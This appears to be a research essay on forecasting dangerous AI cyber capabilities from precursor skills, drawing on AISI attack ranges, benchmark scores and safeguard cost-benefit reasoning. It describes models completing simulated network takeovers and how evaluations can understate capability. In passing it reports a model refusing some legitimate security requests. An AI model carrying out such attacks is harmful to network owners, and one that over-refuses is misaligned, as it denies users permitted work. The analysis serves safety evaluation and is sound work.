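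OpenAI acts before it is sure that a model has crossed a threshold. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 9, 2026) rated GPT-5.6 Sol as High in cybersecurity, the level below Critical. That August, OpenAI reported that it couldn't rule out the Critical level for an upcoming model, Astra, because of its strong results in preliminary tests. Earlier models had also reached High, so that rating didn't indicate when a model might reach Critical.

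Pistillo (2025), in *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'*, argues that precursory capabilities should replace these thresholds altogether. Thresholds often use vague terms, and people could reasonably disagree about whether a model gives "meaningfully improved assistance" to someone building a weapon. It is easier to agree on a test for a specific skill. Under this proposal, standards bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization would draw up a common list of precursory skills for each dangerous capability. The list could also serve as a "best-guess forecasting tool". It would give the order in which skills should appear but not the time between them, so forecasters would need other evidence to estimate dates.

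### Is any skill really necessary?

A thief who can't pick locks could still get into the vault by bribing a guard or drilling through the wall, so lock-picking is necessary for only one kind of burglary. The cup game has the same problem, because a model that can't track the ball internally can write down where it is.

Pistillo and Stix present their list of skills for scheming as an illustration and recommend that later versions connect the skills in a network. A network can contain several routes to the same capability, so evaluators could concentrate on the skills that all the known routes share. They would still miss a route that nobody had thought of. Pistillo wants the list to be as comprehensive as reasonably possible and updated regularly as understanding improves, but updates fill a gap only after someone notices it, which may be after the dangerous capability has arrived.

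Evaluators can also miss a skill on their list if they give the model too few tokens to show it. The token limit makes a large difference in tests of hacking ability. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), AISI explains that it limits models to 2.5 million tokens per task when it measures trends, so that results stay comparable over the years. Without the limit, the newest models succeeded so often that AISI couldn't calculate a time horizon. Someone deciding whether a model is safe needs results from tests with a high limit, even though a low one is suitable for tracking trends.

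### What a cyberattack requires

An autonomous cyberattack is a good case for testing these ideas, because it has many dependent steps and evaluators have measured it repeatedly. State tracking and binding could plausibly help throughout such an attack, but so could ordinary knowledge and search:

| Part of the attack | State tracking or binding | Knowledge or search |
|---|---|---|
| Mapping the network | Recording which program runs on which machine | Recognizing programs that are often weak |
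| Finding a flaw | Following how a program's variables change | Knowing common kinds of flaw and checking many candidates |
| Using stolen passwords | Matching each password to its account | Knowing where systems keep passwords |
| Moving between machines | Recording what access the model has on each one | Searching for a route to the target |
| Recovering from a mistake | Knowing what its own commands changed | Working out why a command failed |

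Most of the middle column doesn't have to happen inside the model. The model can save a list of passwords in a file or check again what is running on a machine. Recovering from mistakes is probably the hardest to move outside the model, because a command may have side effects that the model doesn't check for, as often happened in *EnvSimBench*.

The security-testing company Irregular has seen failures of this sort in simulated attacks. Its *CyScenarioBench* reports that models often do well on single tasks, such as writing code or analyzing a network, but fail when they have to put the tasks in sequence, follow a branching plan or fix their own errors. It concludes that single-task tests underestimate the risk. But if models do worse once the tasks are combined, one would expect single-task tests to overestimate what they can do.

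These failures look like the model losing track of state, but they could equally come from poor planning or from not knowing what to try next. The Decoder makes a similar point about AISI's tests, which can't show whether a model failed because it lacked hacking skill or because it couldn't sustain a plan through a long attack. Evaluators could test whether lost state is the cause by giving the model a record of the network that outside software keeps up to date. If the model still failed, a better score on the cup game would have been a false alarm.

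### The first completed range

In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to overcome the small company network, a range called The Last Ones, finishing it in 3 of 10 attempts. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the range has 32 steps, from initial exploration of the network to full takeover, and would take a human expert about 20 hours. It was easier than many real networks because it had no active defenders or defensive software, and models weren't penalized for setting off alarms. The model also started with access to the network.

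Partial scores had risen before anyone saw a complete attack. Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model, averaged 16 of the 32 steps and never finished. Mythos Preview averaged 22, but its three complete runs account for 96 of its roughly 220 steps. Its seven incomplete runs averaged only about 18, little more than Opus 4.6's average. This suggests that the range has a difficult stretch around the middle, and that a model that gets through it has a good chance of finishing.

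The all-or-nothing formula weakly supports the same conclusion. If every step carries the same risk and a run ends at its first failure, an average of 16 steps corresponds to a step accuracy of about 95% and a completion rate of about 22%. At that rate, Opus 4.6 would have had about a 9% chance of failing all ten attempts. Unequal risk across steps would explain its result better than bad luck, but ten runs are too few to be sure.

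A forecaster who had followed the step counts would therefore have known that models could already get halfway. That is a useful warning, but to estimate when models would get the whole way, the forecaster would also have needed to know what was stopping them in the middle, which step counts don't show.

AISI's tests of single hacking skills gave earlier warning. Each exercise requires a model to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text called a flag. No model could complete any expert-level exercises before April 2025, but a year later Mythos Preview succeeded at 73% of them. If breaking into a single hard target is a precursor to taking over a network, the precursor appeared up to a year before the first complete attack. This is one case, picked in hindsight, and the precursor is itself a hacking skill.

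Capabilities can jump without a new model release. AISI later tested a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview, which finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. A rise from 3 to 6 could easily be luck, but the newer checkpoint was also the first to complete a second range, Cooling Tower, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. Someone who tests only the first version of each model could miss such a change.

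### The hardest range

The next jump came on Zero Energy, AISI's hardest range, where GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded and both Astra models succeeded in every completed run. Constantin reports that AISI built the range with the security firm SpecterOps and that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed its design. GPT-6 Astra typically took 42.6 hours and $429 of compute. GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and $168, and its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. GPT-6 Astra's success rate was already 100%, so further progress could be seen in time and cost but not in the success rate.

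Even apart from the disabled safeguards, the attack was easier than it would be in practice. Nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended. The results don't show that these models could break into a well-defended company. These conditions matter less for the comparison with Sol if all the models faced them.

None of the state-tracking or binding tests discussed so far gave warning of this change. If anything, counting capacity had moved in the opposite direction, falling in OpenAI's recent models, and *LEAPS* didn't include Astra.

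There is also some reason to doubt that poor state tracking held Sol back. The Decoder reports that Sol nearly completed all 32 steps of The Last Ones, which a model that constantly lost its place could hardly do. AISI observed the Astra models forming hypotheses, running experiments, and building or repairing their own tools, which it hadn't seen in its ranges before. This suggests that the models improved more at searching for a way in than at keeping track of their progress. But Zero Energy may also have required a longer attack, and a model that keeps better track of what it has tried can search better, so the two explanations are hard to distinguish.

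Tests aimed directly at hacking did only somewhat better as warnings. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found that success rates were still low on FrontierCyber, a set of challenges built from real systems. GPT-5.5 had already found the most severe flaws that Sol found, so Irregular saw no new threshold there. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the next model solved 86 of the 226 challenges (38%), compared with Sol's 34 (15%). Between the same two models, the score on Zero Energy went from zero to full marks. FrontierCyber's graded score makes the change look less abrupt, but Sol's 15% alone gave little indication of how soon the rise would come.

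AISI had also underestimated the pace of progress. In November 2025 the institute estimated that the length of hacking task a model could complete was doubling every 8 months, and in February 2026 it shortened this to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. By May, Mythos Preview was solving all six of the longest tasks every time, even with the token limit, so the tasks had become too easy to measure further progress.

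### Missed warnings and false alarms

How good a warning has to be depends on what a developer would do with it. Suppose safeguards cost C, and would prevent harm worth H if the model turned out to be dangerous. If q is the probability that it is dangerous, the safeguards are worth having when

q × H > C, or q > C/H.

If the harm would be a hundred times the cost of the safeguards, the developer should use them whenever the probability of harm is above 1%. In the earlier example, 5% of models were dangerous, so the safeguards were worthwhile before anyone ran a test. Finding a precursor, whether common or rare, wouldn't change that decision.

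A narrow test could change it only by showing that the model lacks a necessary skill. If the skill is truly necessary, the probability of danger falls to zero. But suppose that 20% of dangerous models fail the test because they can work around the limit, and that 40% of harmless models fail it too. The probability that a model which fails is dangerous is then

0.05 × 0.2 / (0.05 × 0.2 + 0.95 × 0.4) = 2.6%,

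which is still above 1%. A poor score on the cup game is therefore a weak reason to leave safeguards off.

Warnings matter more for expensive measures, such as pausing a training run. If a pause is worthwhile only above a probability of 25%, the common precursor in the example would not justify one. The rare precursor would, because it raises the probability to 50%. A developer who paused for the common precursor would be wrong about 94% of the time and would probably soon ignore the test.

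Even ordinary safeguards have a downside. OpenAI reports that when it tested attempts to get forbidden help with hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for Sol. For accounts OpenAI considers higher risk, Astra also refuses a broader range of potentially risky requests, presumably including some from people doing legitimate security work.

False alarms are hard to count because a warning that prompts people to fix their software can prevent the harm it warned of, and will then look mistaken. The research group Epoch AI recounts that Anthropic considered Mythos Preview dangerous enough to start an initiative costing more than $100 million to secure critical software. Skeptics replied that GPT-5.5 did about as well on a range of hacking benchmarks and that its release didn't lead to a catastrophe. It is fairer to judge a warning by whether the model had the ability than by whether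 harm followed. OpenAI's August warning about Astra meets that standard, because AISI concluded in December that its results supported the Critical rating for both Astra models. That warning came from testing Astra itself before its release, so it left time for safeguards but didn't predict the ability before it existed.

Safeguards on one company's model also don't protect against misuse of models that anyone can download. The Decoder reports that open models trail the leading closed ones by about seven months on The Last Ones. If the same gap held for Zero Energy, an open model would solve it by about the middle of 2027. This estimate is based on a single range and could be well off, but defenders can use it to prepare without a theory of what open models still lack.

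### Telling developers what to fix

Publishing a narrow limit lets outsiders track it but also helps developers fix it. A program that generates new test items can also generate training data. Liu and Lee lifted a video model's shell-game limit with synthetic examples in three minutes. If a limit like that were the last obstacle to a dangerous capability, describing it precisely could help developers remove it, and outsiders would lose the warning it provided.

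Pistillo and Stix address a related problem: news that a model has acquired a precursory capability could be dangerous in itself or spur competitors to catch up. They recommend that developers report precursors to government institutes such as AISI as soon as internal tests reveal them, and that the institutes protect the information more strictly as a model gets closer to a red line, classifying it if necessary. When Pistillo and Stix wrote, companies were often slower to report. OpenAI, for example, released GPT-4o in May 2024 and published its system card in August.

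The concern seems weak for state tracking and binding. Developers have good reason to improve such widely useful abilities, and they see the failures in their own products even if no one publishes a paper. Secrecy would mostly keep outsiders from checking whether the limits still hold. The case for withholding information is stronger when a limit matters mainly for attacks and is easy to lift, because few developers would already be working on it. For such a limit, publishing the scores while withholding the test items may not be enough, since image-model developers were able to train on the format of GenEval without using its prompts. The task description would have to stay private too, and outsiders would have to rely on an institute such as AISI to run the test and report when the result changes.
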